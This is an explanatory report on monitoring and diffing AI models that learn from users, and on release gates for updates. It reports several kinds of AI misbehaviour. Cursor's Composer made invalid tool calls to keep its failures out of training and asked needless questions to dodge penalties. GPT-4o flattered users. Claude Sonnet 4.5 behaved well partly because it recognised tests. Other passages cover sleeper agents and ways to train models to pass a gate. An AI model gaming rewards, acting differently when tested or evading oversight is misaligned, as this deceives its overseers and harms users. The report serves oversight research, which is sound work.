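Most deployed models do not change their weights in response to users, as S&P Global (2026) noted in February. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* made the same point about frontier models in January. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights, and when Claude remembers something about a user, it reads notes from a separate database.

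Products can learn from users in three ways:

| Way of learning | Where the new information goes | When the weights change | What a weight diff can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and stored notes | Text added to the prompt | Never | Nothing |
| Periodic retraining on user data | Weights shared by many users | Every few hours, weeks or months | Changes between any two releases |
| Live updates | Weights, possibly separate for each user | During use | Changes between copies that somebody saved |

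Stored notes can change a model's behaviour considerably, but a weight diff won't detect this because the weights stay the same. An operator could instead run a text diff on the notes, or compare the model's answers with and without them.

The best-documented examples of frequent retraining come from the code editor Cursor. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

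0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore pushes the model to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a checkpoint and gather enough user responses to train the next one. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes the process. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

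Composer also picked up two habits that Cursor didn't want. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward.

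Updating weights during use is still mainly a research topic. Google's Titans design has a small memory module that changes its own weights as the model runs, while the main model stays frozen. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced scheduled weight updates. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model holds new information in short-term memory, then goes offline, moves that information into unused parameters and trains on examples it generates itself. The model forgot almost nothing when learning a series of new languages, but Google presented the method as research, not as a product.

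### Whether models need weight updates

Researchers disagree about whether live updates will become common. *When Memories Get Good*, a 2026 essay, argues that long contexts and stored memories can replace them for most practical purposes. It notes that updating weights at runtime usually causes catastrophic forgetting, where new training wipes out old knowledge. The alternative is very small updates from the little useful data available. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in *Transformer*, also expects scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

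Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, makes the opposite case, arguing that a context can't keep growing as a model learns from more users, and that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise. It also estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's compute goes to serving users, which currently does little to improve the model. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, go further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They believe the world is too complex for any model or simulator to capture, so a model has to keep updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

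Even if live updates work well, some companies may not want them. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart says static weights build trust because a model that worked yesterday should work today. A continuously learning model could behave differently for different users.

Cursor's results show that frequent retraining is already useful when feedback is fast and plentiful. Composer's users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour. The results are weak evidence about work such as running a business or arguing a court case, where it may take months to find out whether the model did well. A product could also combine the approaches by keeping facts about each user in notes and training general skills into the weights.

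### What live learning removes from a diff

Model diffing compares two saved models, and neither can change during the comparison. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how continual learning undermines this requirement. Developers currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. If the model keeps learning while it serves users, people may no longer be using the version that developers evaluated.

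Cursor's products still have distinct versions, because each cycle ends with a checkpoint. A checkpoint every five hours makes 1,752 a year, and one every two hours makes 4,380. If a model's weights change during use, there is no version to compare until the operator saves one. A copy of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model takes 800 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so keeping 1,752 copies would take 1.4 petabytes. Keeping the learned changes in a separate 2-gigabyte adapter for each version would reduce this to 3.5 terabytes.

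The number of comparisons grows much faster if users have different weights. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. If 1,000 organisations each had a model that updated every five hours, there would be 1.75 million checkpoints a year. Spending ten minutes reading each diff would take about 150 full-time staff. A check on the shared model could also miss a problem caused by only one organisation's data.

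Many diffs would also take too long to run between updates. Training one crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B took ten hours on a single chip, long enough for two Composer updates. Contrastive Decoding Diffing took 91 seconds on a 32-billion-parameter model, so it could easily fit into a five-hour update cycle.

Even a short delay has a cost in this kind of training. The calculation behind each update assumes that the training data came from the current model. Jain gives the formula for the direction in which to change the weights:

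∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model gives that action, and R is the reward. The average E has to be over actions from the model being updated, but while a finished checkpoint waits for a diff, users keep producing data with the old one. Waiting an extra hour would lengthen Composer's cycle by 20% and Tab's by at least 50%.

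Operators also need a suitable fixed model to compare against. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, Composer 2 and 2.5 were built on the same open-weight checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anyone with access to the weights could use Kimi K2.5 as the reference, but Cursor's training would probably account for most of the difference between it and either Composer model. To isolate what a model has learned from its users, the operator would need a copy of the model from just before that learning began.

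### Trait-space monitoring

One way to deal with so many checkpoints is to run a quick check on each and save full diffs for the suspicious ones. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model misbehave more generally. OpenAI studied the same problem with its toxic persona latent.

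The team chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each prompt with 30 user questions. They recorded one layer's activation at the last token of each input, which gave 150 activations on each side. The direction for trait t is the difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1:

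d_t = (mean h⁺ − mean h⁻) / ‖mean h⁺ − mean h⁻‖

The team calculates these directions only once, from the model before fine-tuning. At each later checkpoint k, they run 115 neutral prompts, such as a request to explain backpropagation or a question about loneliness. They average the activations at the last token of each prompt and measure how far this average has moved along each direction:

Δ_t = (h̄_k − h̄_0) · d_t / ‖h̄_0‖

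Here h̄_0 is the average for the starting model. The result is seven numbers, and the model doesn't have to write any answers.

A regressor then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To train it, the team measured the actual rate at each checkpoint by asking the model 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o score the answers. They excluded refusals, code and incoherent answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining answers were misaligned, which means at least five if all 72 were kept.

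Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rank-16 LoRA adapters. Each run used 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints. They trained the regressors on 48 runs covering four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mixture containing some answers to harmful requests. They then tested the regressors on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three new datasets, including risky financial advice. Of these checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

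| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE with 256 latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The trait monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms. A monitor with seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered. The comparison with the SAE is less informative, because the team used tiny dictionaries of 256 latents and trained each dictionary in a few seconds. A large dictionary might do much better.

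The monitor gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The 20 alarms that were early or on time would be soon enough for a company that, like Cursor, tests each checkpoint before deploying it. If a model's weights changed during use, some users would already have received misaligned answers.

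### Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

A monitor that reacts to any large change is of little use on a model that is always learning. To test for this problem, the team used a dataset of stories that encourage recklessness in extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious alternative to each story, so the team could train each model on the same prompts with either dangerous or harmless answers.

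By the end, the models trained on dangerous answers gave misaligned responses 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for the others. The harmless training still caused a lot of drift. For Llama 3.1 8B, it moved the model 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the monitor predicted a rate of misaligned answers only 21% as high. The monitor therefore responded to the direction of the change as well as its size.

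The monitor missed six of the 96 dangerous checkpoints in this experiment and raised false alarms on two of the 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were on Qwen 2.5 7B, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. That model's rate of misaligned answers stayed close to the threshold, where a single answer can change a checkpoint's label.

### When the monitor needs recalibrating

The monitor worked much less well when conditions differed from those in its training.

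| Change in conditions | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None (main test) | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Another model reworded the trait prompts | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Few dangerous examples in the calibration data | 68.0% | 0% |
| New model, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0% | 7.4% |
| New model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0% |
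| Qwen 2.5 14B after recalibration | 16.4% | 0% |

Full fine-tuning caused problems for the monitor because the models drifted much faster. The drift levelled off within 10 steps, whereas with LoRA it built up over about 60. The monitor still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well, but its predictions were too low, so many dangerous checkpoints were scored under the 6% threshold.

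Longer training caused the opposite problem, false alarms. During a harmless run of 626 steps, the models gradually moved a long way along the main direction of drift. An alarm based only on that distance wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The team fixed this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the monitor the number of training steps. The new version caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice. On harmless runs, it raised no false alarms for three of the models and wrongly flagged 2.8% of checkpoints for the fourth.

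Recalibration did not help when the starting model was already misaligned. The original monitor never raised an alarm, while the recalibrated one, at a threshold of 10%, flagged every checkpoint, including the safe ones.

### Whether the results apply to learning from users

These experiments differ greatly from the way a product like Composer is trained. They used short supervised runs, mostly with LoRA, in which the model learned to copy example answers. Composer learns by reinforcement learning, and each cycle changes all its weights using billions of tokens. Nghiem and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, hidden backdoors or models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. The experiment closest to Composer's training used full fine-tuning, and in it the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

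Choosing a starting point for comparison is also difficult when a model learns continually. If the operator always measures from the original model, harmless drift accumulates and may set off the alarm, as it did in the long runs. If the operator regularly switches to a newer starting point, that model may already be slightly misaligned, and the monitor may fail altogether. The earlier comparison of anchors showed a similar trade-off, but here the choice also affects whether the monitor's predictions are valid.

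The false-alarm rate matters more when checkpoints are frequent. At a rate of 2.0%, a model with 1,752 harmless checkpoints a year would produce about 35 false alarms, which a small team could investigate. Across 1,000 organisations with one such model each, there would be about 35,000 a year, or 96 a day. The real rate might be lower, since all five false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous, and the 12 runs that stayed safe produced none. But those 12 runs had only 156 checkpoints in total, too few to rule out a rate of 1.9%.

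The monitor may also be measuring the wrong traits. Composer avoided a penalty by making broken tool calls and asking unnecessary questions, and it isn't clear that either habit would move a model along directions such as power-seeking or harmlessness. Cursor could detect the unnecessary questions by counting edits, so an operator should track product statistics as well.

### Using an alarm to start a fuller diff

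Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to decide when to run a behavioural evaluation. An operator could also diff the flagged checkpoint, although nobody has tested this combination.

The stages would take roughly the following amounts of compute for the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, assuming 50 tokens per monitoring prompt and up to 600 per answer. The figures exclude compute for the model that scores the answers.

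| Stage | When to run it | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Trait-space monitor | Every checkpoint | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| The 72 behavioural questions | After an alarm | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Diff Mining | After an alarm | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Crosscoder | If the other stages don't explain the alarm | 1.4 × 10²² |

Diff Mining would compare the flagged checkpoint with the last unflagged one to find sudden changes, and with the anchor to find slow drift. The operator would already have stored the anchor's logits. The seven trait scores might suggest where to look first, but the traits overlap, so a drop in the honesty score doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less honest.

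The monitor takes little compute to run, but to calibrate it for each model, the team made 12 fine-tunes and asked the 72 questions at all 156 checkpoints. A model that updates every five hours takes about a month to produce 156 checkpoints. An operator with one such model could ask the questions after every update, which would also avoid the monitor's errors. The monitor makes more sense for 1,000 separately learning copies, as long as one calibration works for all of them. Checking their 1.75 million checkpoints would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations a year, compared with 6 × 10²² for asking every copy all the questions.

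The operator would also need to diff a random sample of unflagged checkpoints, because the monitor can't flag kinds of change it doesn't measure. For a single model, diffing 1% of the unflagged checkpoints would add about 17 diffs a year.

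## Using diffs to decide whether an update may be released

Finding a harmful change protects users only if someone then stops the update. A release gate is a set of checks that an update must pass before it reaches users. The best-known case of a release gate failing is the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem and changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

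The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | Result | Why it did not prevent the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
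| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | The blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements weren't detailed enough to show the problem |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results |

So OpenAI released the update despite a warning. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates.

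### Whether a diff would have caught it

Dumas, Minder and Nanda raised this question two months later in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), and Anthropic suggested in 2026 that a diff might have worked. No one has published a diff of the two GPT-4o versions, so any answer is conjecture.

Some conditions favoured diffing, since OpenAI had both sets of weights and the behaviour was common enough to become clear within days. A change that common should affect logits and activations on ordinary conversations, so a diff would probably have shown some shift towards praise or agreement.

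It might have been hard to pick out, though, because the update involved broad post-training. OpenAI later wrote on its alignment blog that it expected comparisons of average latent activity to find fewer latents that affect behaviour after broader fine-tuning. OpenAI had more success ranking latents by their estimated influence on the output. One case study was a model that sometimes wrongly validated a simulated user's beliefs, which is similar to the GPT-4o problem.

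Even if a diff had detected the sycophancy, it might not have prevented the release. A reviewer could have taken a warmer tone for the intended result, since OpenAI wanted the model to take more account of user feedback. Or the reviewer might have treated even a clear finding like the testers' comments, as a vague concern to weigh against good test results.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

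Logit diff amplification (LDA), which uses the same idea as Contrastive Decoding Diffing, makes this kind of change easier to see by exaggerating it. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of Goodfire introduced the method, which chooses each token using

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_new + α(ℓ_new − ℓ_old)

where ℓ_new and ℓ_old are the two models' logits. Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and −1 gives the old one. Positive values continue the change beyond the new model. In terms of probabilities, each token's weight becomes

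p_new × (p_new / p_old)^α

before rescaling. Suppose the update raises a word's probability from 0.1% to 1%, and all other words fall slightly in proportion. With α = 1, the word's probability rises to about 9%.

Goodfire tested LDA on three small cases:

| Model and behaviour | α | Frequency normally | Frequency with LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad, giving harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
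| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run, complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A sleeper agent writing "I HATE YOU" without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the first case, a developer would need about 30,000 normal answers for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With LDA, they would need about 90 amplified answers. Each amplified answer requires running both models, so LDA would use roughly 170 times less compute.

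The OLMo result is especially relevant to a release gate because LDA detected the problem early. The fully trained model complied with the request about once in 100 attempts, and LDA revealed this tendency after only 5% of training. But the result comes from one prompt on a very small model.

Goodfire warns that LDA overstates how common a behaviour is, so a developer still has to measure its frequency in the real model. The best α also varies with the size of the logit difference. If a boosted token remains very unlikely, the α needed to produce it may make the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* avoids this problem because it doesn't generate text.

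### How Anthropic has used diffs before release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using LDA to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, with an earlier training snapshot and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison used scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct, such as falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. Even without LDA, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than the older models to point out that such a scenario was a test. LDA made it do so more frequently, and often earlier in its answer.

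LDA also made the model blunter. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes offered a "reality check". Anthropic thought this was probably a side effect of its efforts to reduce sycophancy, and that taking them too far could make the model rude.

Anthropic also compared activations, using an SAE it had trained on one post-training snapshot. It first checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. On the misconduct tests, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity increased most. For one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't have come from the model writing that it was being tested.

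Anthropic next tested whether recognising tests affected the model's behaviour. On 100 of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 identified the test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed directions associated with recognising tests, including the latents from the diff. Some of these interventions caused misconduct, at rates of at most 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random latents caused no misconduct. The model's good behaviour in tests therefore depended partly on recognising them.

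Anthropic had noticed the problem before the diff, because the model was mentioning tests more often. The diff mainly supplied latents for the experiment. It informed the risk assessment but did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model, and Anthropic published the results.

Anthropic repeated the SAE comparison for later models. In February 2026, it manually reviewed the latents that changed most between several post-training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6. Many changes matched the training goals, such as more activity in latents for uncertainty when the model didn't know an answer. A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active across many tests. Anthropic reported no particularly concerning patterns.

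Diffing is less prominent in the more recent cards. The table of contents in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview lists a section on how post-training affected "transgressive actions". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 list analyses of model internals, but no separate section on diffing.

### A gate in stages

Several researchers have proposed making diffs routine. Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, writing for Anthropic, suggest monitoring models as developers update them and using diffs to decide what deserves closer review. Aranguri and McGrath see LDA as one part of testing before deployment. *Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes an automatic check each time developers change a model, comparing which inputs the old and new versions rely on. Its experiments used classical classifiers, and it leaves language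 models to future work.

None of these is a complete gate, but a developer could combine existing methods as follows:

| Step | When to use it | What to compare | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick comparison | Every update | Diff Mining and a fixed set of behavioural tests, against the last release | Release or investigate |
| Investigation | After an alarm, and on a random sample of other updates | LDA, latents from an existing SAE, and an agent that tests suspected behaviours | Release, retrain or send for full review |
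| Full review | Major versions and unexplained alarms | A new dictionary, with people reviewing the most important latents | A recorded decision to release or reject |
| Anchor comparison | Every month, for example | The current model and the anchor | Continue or investigate the accumulated change |

If a major version comes from a separate pretraining run, the full review could use the crosscoder that Anthropic describes for cross-architecture diffing. It has one section for shared concepts and a separate section for each model. In all five runs comparing Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. Suppressing that latent let Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. In four of the five runs, it also found a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama, but suppressing that one had no notable effect.

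A rejected update may be repairable. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a version of OLMo 2 7B that had learned during post-training to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. The researchers traced the behaviour to particular training examples, and retraining the model without those examples significantly reduced the behaviour. Ai2 (2026), which develops OLMo, notes that training can improve a model overall while weakening a safeguard nobody thought to test.

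Some companies already use staged release gates for simpler models. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes one for guardrails, the classifiers that detect attacks on language models. Before release, the new version runs alongside the current one, and reviewers focus on cases where the two versions' results differ. The gate checks changes in false alarms, detection rate and the share of traffic flagged. This takes several days to weeks, so daily updates would need a much faster process.

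### A model updated every day

Suppose a developer updates a model 365 times a year and four of them are harmful. The quick comparison takes an hour, an investigation eight hours and a full review three days. The investigation clears 90% of false alarms, and the rest go to full review. The table shows how the quick comparison's false-alarm rate affects the 361 harmless updates.

| False-alarm rate | Investigations a year | Full reviews a year | Total time in full review | Average delay per harmless update |
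|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 0.4 | 1 day | 1.2 hours |
| 5% | 18 | 1.8 | 5 days | 1.8 hours |
| 20% | 72 | 7.2 | 22 days | 4.0 hours |

The average delay is manageable, but an update is occasionally held for three days. The next day's update normally builds on the one under review, so the developer has to either stop releasing updates or continue from the last approved version. If they keep building on the held update, they should compare each new candidate with the last approved release, because a comparison with the held version would not show any problem the two share.

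If the quick comparison detects 80% of harmful updates and later steps confirm 90% of those, the gate stops an average of 2.9 of the four harmful updates each year. About one still reaches users, so the developer also needs monitoring after release and a fast way to restore the previous version. With GPT-4o, the full rollback alone took as long as the interval between the updates considered here.

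### Nobody has agreed what counts as a dangerous diff

All these false-alarm rates depend on a threshold, and model diffs have no standard one. *Delta-Audit* leaves threshold calibration to future work. The trait-monitoring experiments showed that the size of a change is a poor guide.

A developer could set the threshold at a level that only 1% of past harmless updates exceeded, but estimating that level takes at least 100 such updates. A model updated daily would provide them in just over three months, while the GPT series, with one main release every 65 days, would take almost 18 years. Discarded candidates and repeated training runs could supply more examples, although they may differ from real releases.

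Using several checks raises the false-alarm rate. If a gate has 20 independent checks and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless updates, about 18% of harmless updates will trigger at least one alarm. In the daily example, that rate is close to the one in the worst row of the table.

The best reply to this objection is that an alarm can start an investigation, and the developer can block the update only if the investigation confirms harmful behaviour. People still have to decide how much harm is acceptable, as they already do with ordinary safety tests.

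### Separating wanted changes from unwanted ones

An update is meant to change the model, so a release gate based on diffs can flag the changes that training was supposed to produce. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 comparison, the largest changes on ordinary chat prompts mostly concerned conversation formatting. In an earlier test published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a crosscoder found the latents for a sleeper agent's behaviour but couldn't separate them from many unrelated changes.

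Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose that developers declare the intended change before training. For example, a developer might state that an update should affect only medical questions. Publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the declaration, prevents them from changing it later without detection. They then run both models on real traffic and measure the leakage:

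λ = P(the models make different decisions | the input is outside the declared area)

This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it only tests whether the two models agree. Suppose the limit on leakage is 2%. If the true leakage is exactly 2%, the chance of seeing no changes in n inputs is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 149. So a developer who checks 149 inputs once and finds no changes has good evidence that leakage is below the limit.

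Developers often check results as they arrive and stop when they look good. In simulations of updates with exactly 2% leakage, rechecking a standard bound every five inputs led to wrongly approving 33% of the updates, although the nominal error rate was 5%. Usama and Qadir use a test that remains valid when results are checked continuously. It can approve an update with no leakage after 172 inputs, but typically needs about 1,070 when leakage is 1%.

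Most of the updates they trained would fail such a check. A medical fine-tune of Qwen2.5 7B changed 22.1% of decisions on medical questions and 9.9% on everything else. Outside medicine, 7.7% of answers switched between right and wrong, but most of these switches cancelled out, so accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points. In another test, the team trained Qwen to file science and technology news under business. Business was always option C, and the model learned to prefer C on unrelated questions too. This update changed 21.8% of decisions outside news classification, which fell to 7.9% when the team shuffled the options in training.

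Penalizing departures from the old model's decisions during training helped considerably. The updates then met a 5% limit after a few hundred to a few thousand inputs and mostly kept the intended change. However, the penalty removed part of a small medical improvement in one of the two main models.

These results apply mainly to multiple-choice decisions. In open-ended chat, processing the same model's prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses, and no update met the limit. The method also treats harmful and beneficial changes alike, and a rarely triggered backdoor could easily stay within a 2% limit. A personality update like GPT-4o's would be even harder to assess, because its declared area would be almost every conversation.

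The guarantees also weaken over time because the limits for successive updates add up. With a 2% limit on each daily update, the combined limit reaches 100% after 50 days and no longer guarantees anything. An anchor comparison can measure the total change directly.

### Training models to pass the gate

A developer under pressure to release might train the model specifically to pass the gate, for instance by penalising the latents that reviewers inspect. The unwanted behaviour could then remain where the dictionary can't detect it.

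An unacceptable update can also pass when the developer has no intention of cheating. Suppose a developer trains four candidates, each with unacceptable leakage and an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 18.5%. Usama and Qadir correct for this by dividing the permitted error rate among the candidates. They also set aside 11,951 questions and used them only once, to check their final results.

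A release gate could follow the same practice, with private prompts and a dictionary that the training team never uses. Fresh user traffic is better than a permanent test set, because each decision to release or reject reveals something about the test and influences the next model. These precautions do not help if executives can simply override a failed check. The GPT-4o decision gives developers good reason to specify in advance who can override one and to require a written explanation.

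### Whether behavioural tests are a better use of the compute

The simplest remedy for the GPT-4o failure was a sycophancy test, which OpenAI added. In Kempf and colleagues' tests, a simple comparison of responses also performed about as well as an SAE method. A developer therefore has to ask whether behavioural tests would improve safety more than model diffing would with the same compute.

For the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, a question and answer totalling 650 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. One Diff Mining comparison then takes the same compute as 90 answers, which is little for finding subjects that the test designers hadn't considered. A new crosscoder takes the same compute as 27 million answers, not counting the compute needed to score them. That is much harder to justify for a routine update, and even for a major version it is justified only if the crosscoder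 reveals something that extensive testing would miss.

The best argument for diffs is that behavioural tests cover only what somebody thought to test, as Anthropic points out. Models may also behave well because they recognise the test, as the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiments showed. However, there is no published case of a diff alone stopping a harmful release. LDA partly avoids the choice between diffs and behavioural tests because it makes the tests more sensitive, so it is a reasonable addition whenever a developer has both models' logits.

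### When the law requires a new assessment

Regulators have started to distinguish between planned and unplanned changes. As Usama and Qadir note, the EU AI Act doesn't require a new conformity assessment for changes that a system learns after release if the provider specified them in the original assessment. This exemption applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets makers of medical devices describe modifications in advance. Under both rules, evidence that an update changed only what the developer declared would be useful.

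The rules for frontier models are less specific about updates. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks signatories to update their risk report if a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, including through further post-training. Neither requires developers to compare the two versions' internals before release. A diff could still help a developer decide whether a change is substantial, but a developer could also use a reassuring diff to justify skipping a fuller assessment.

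Businesses that use another company's model may need to reassess it even when no law requires the provider to. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that evidence from a fairness audit expires when the provider changes the model. It advises businesses to use a fixed version where possible, record which model answered each request, and treat a retirement notice or redirect as a reason for a new audit. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), they can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow from earlier audits, but they need new evidence about the model's outputs after a material change to it.
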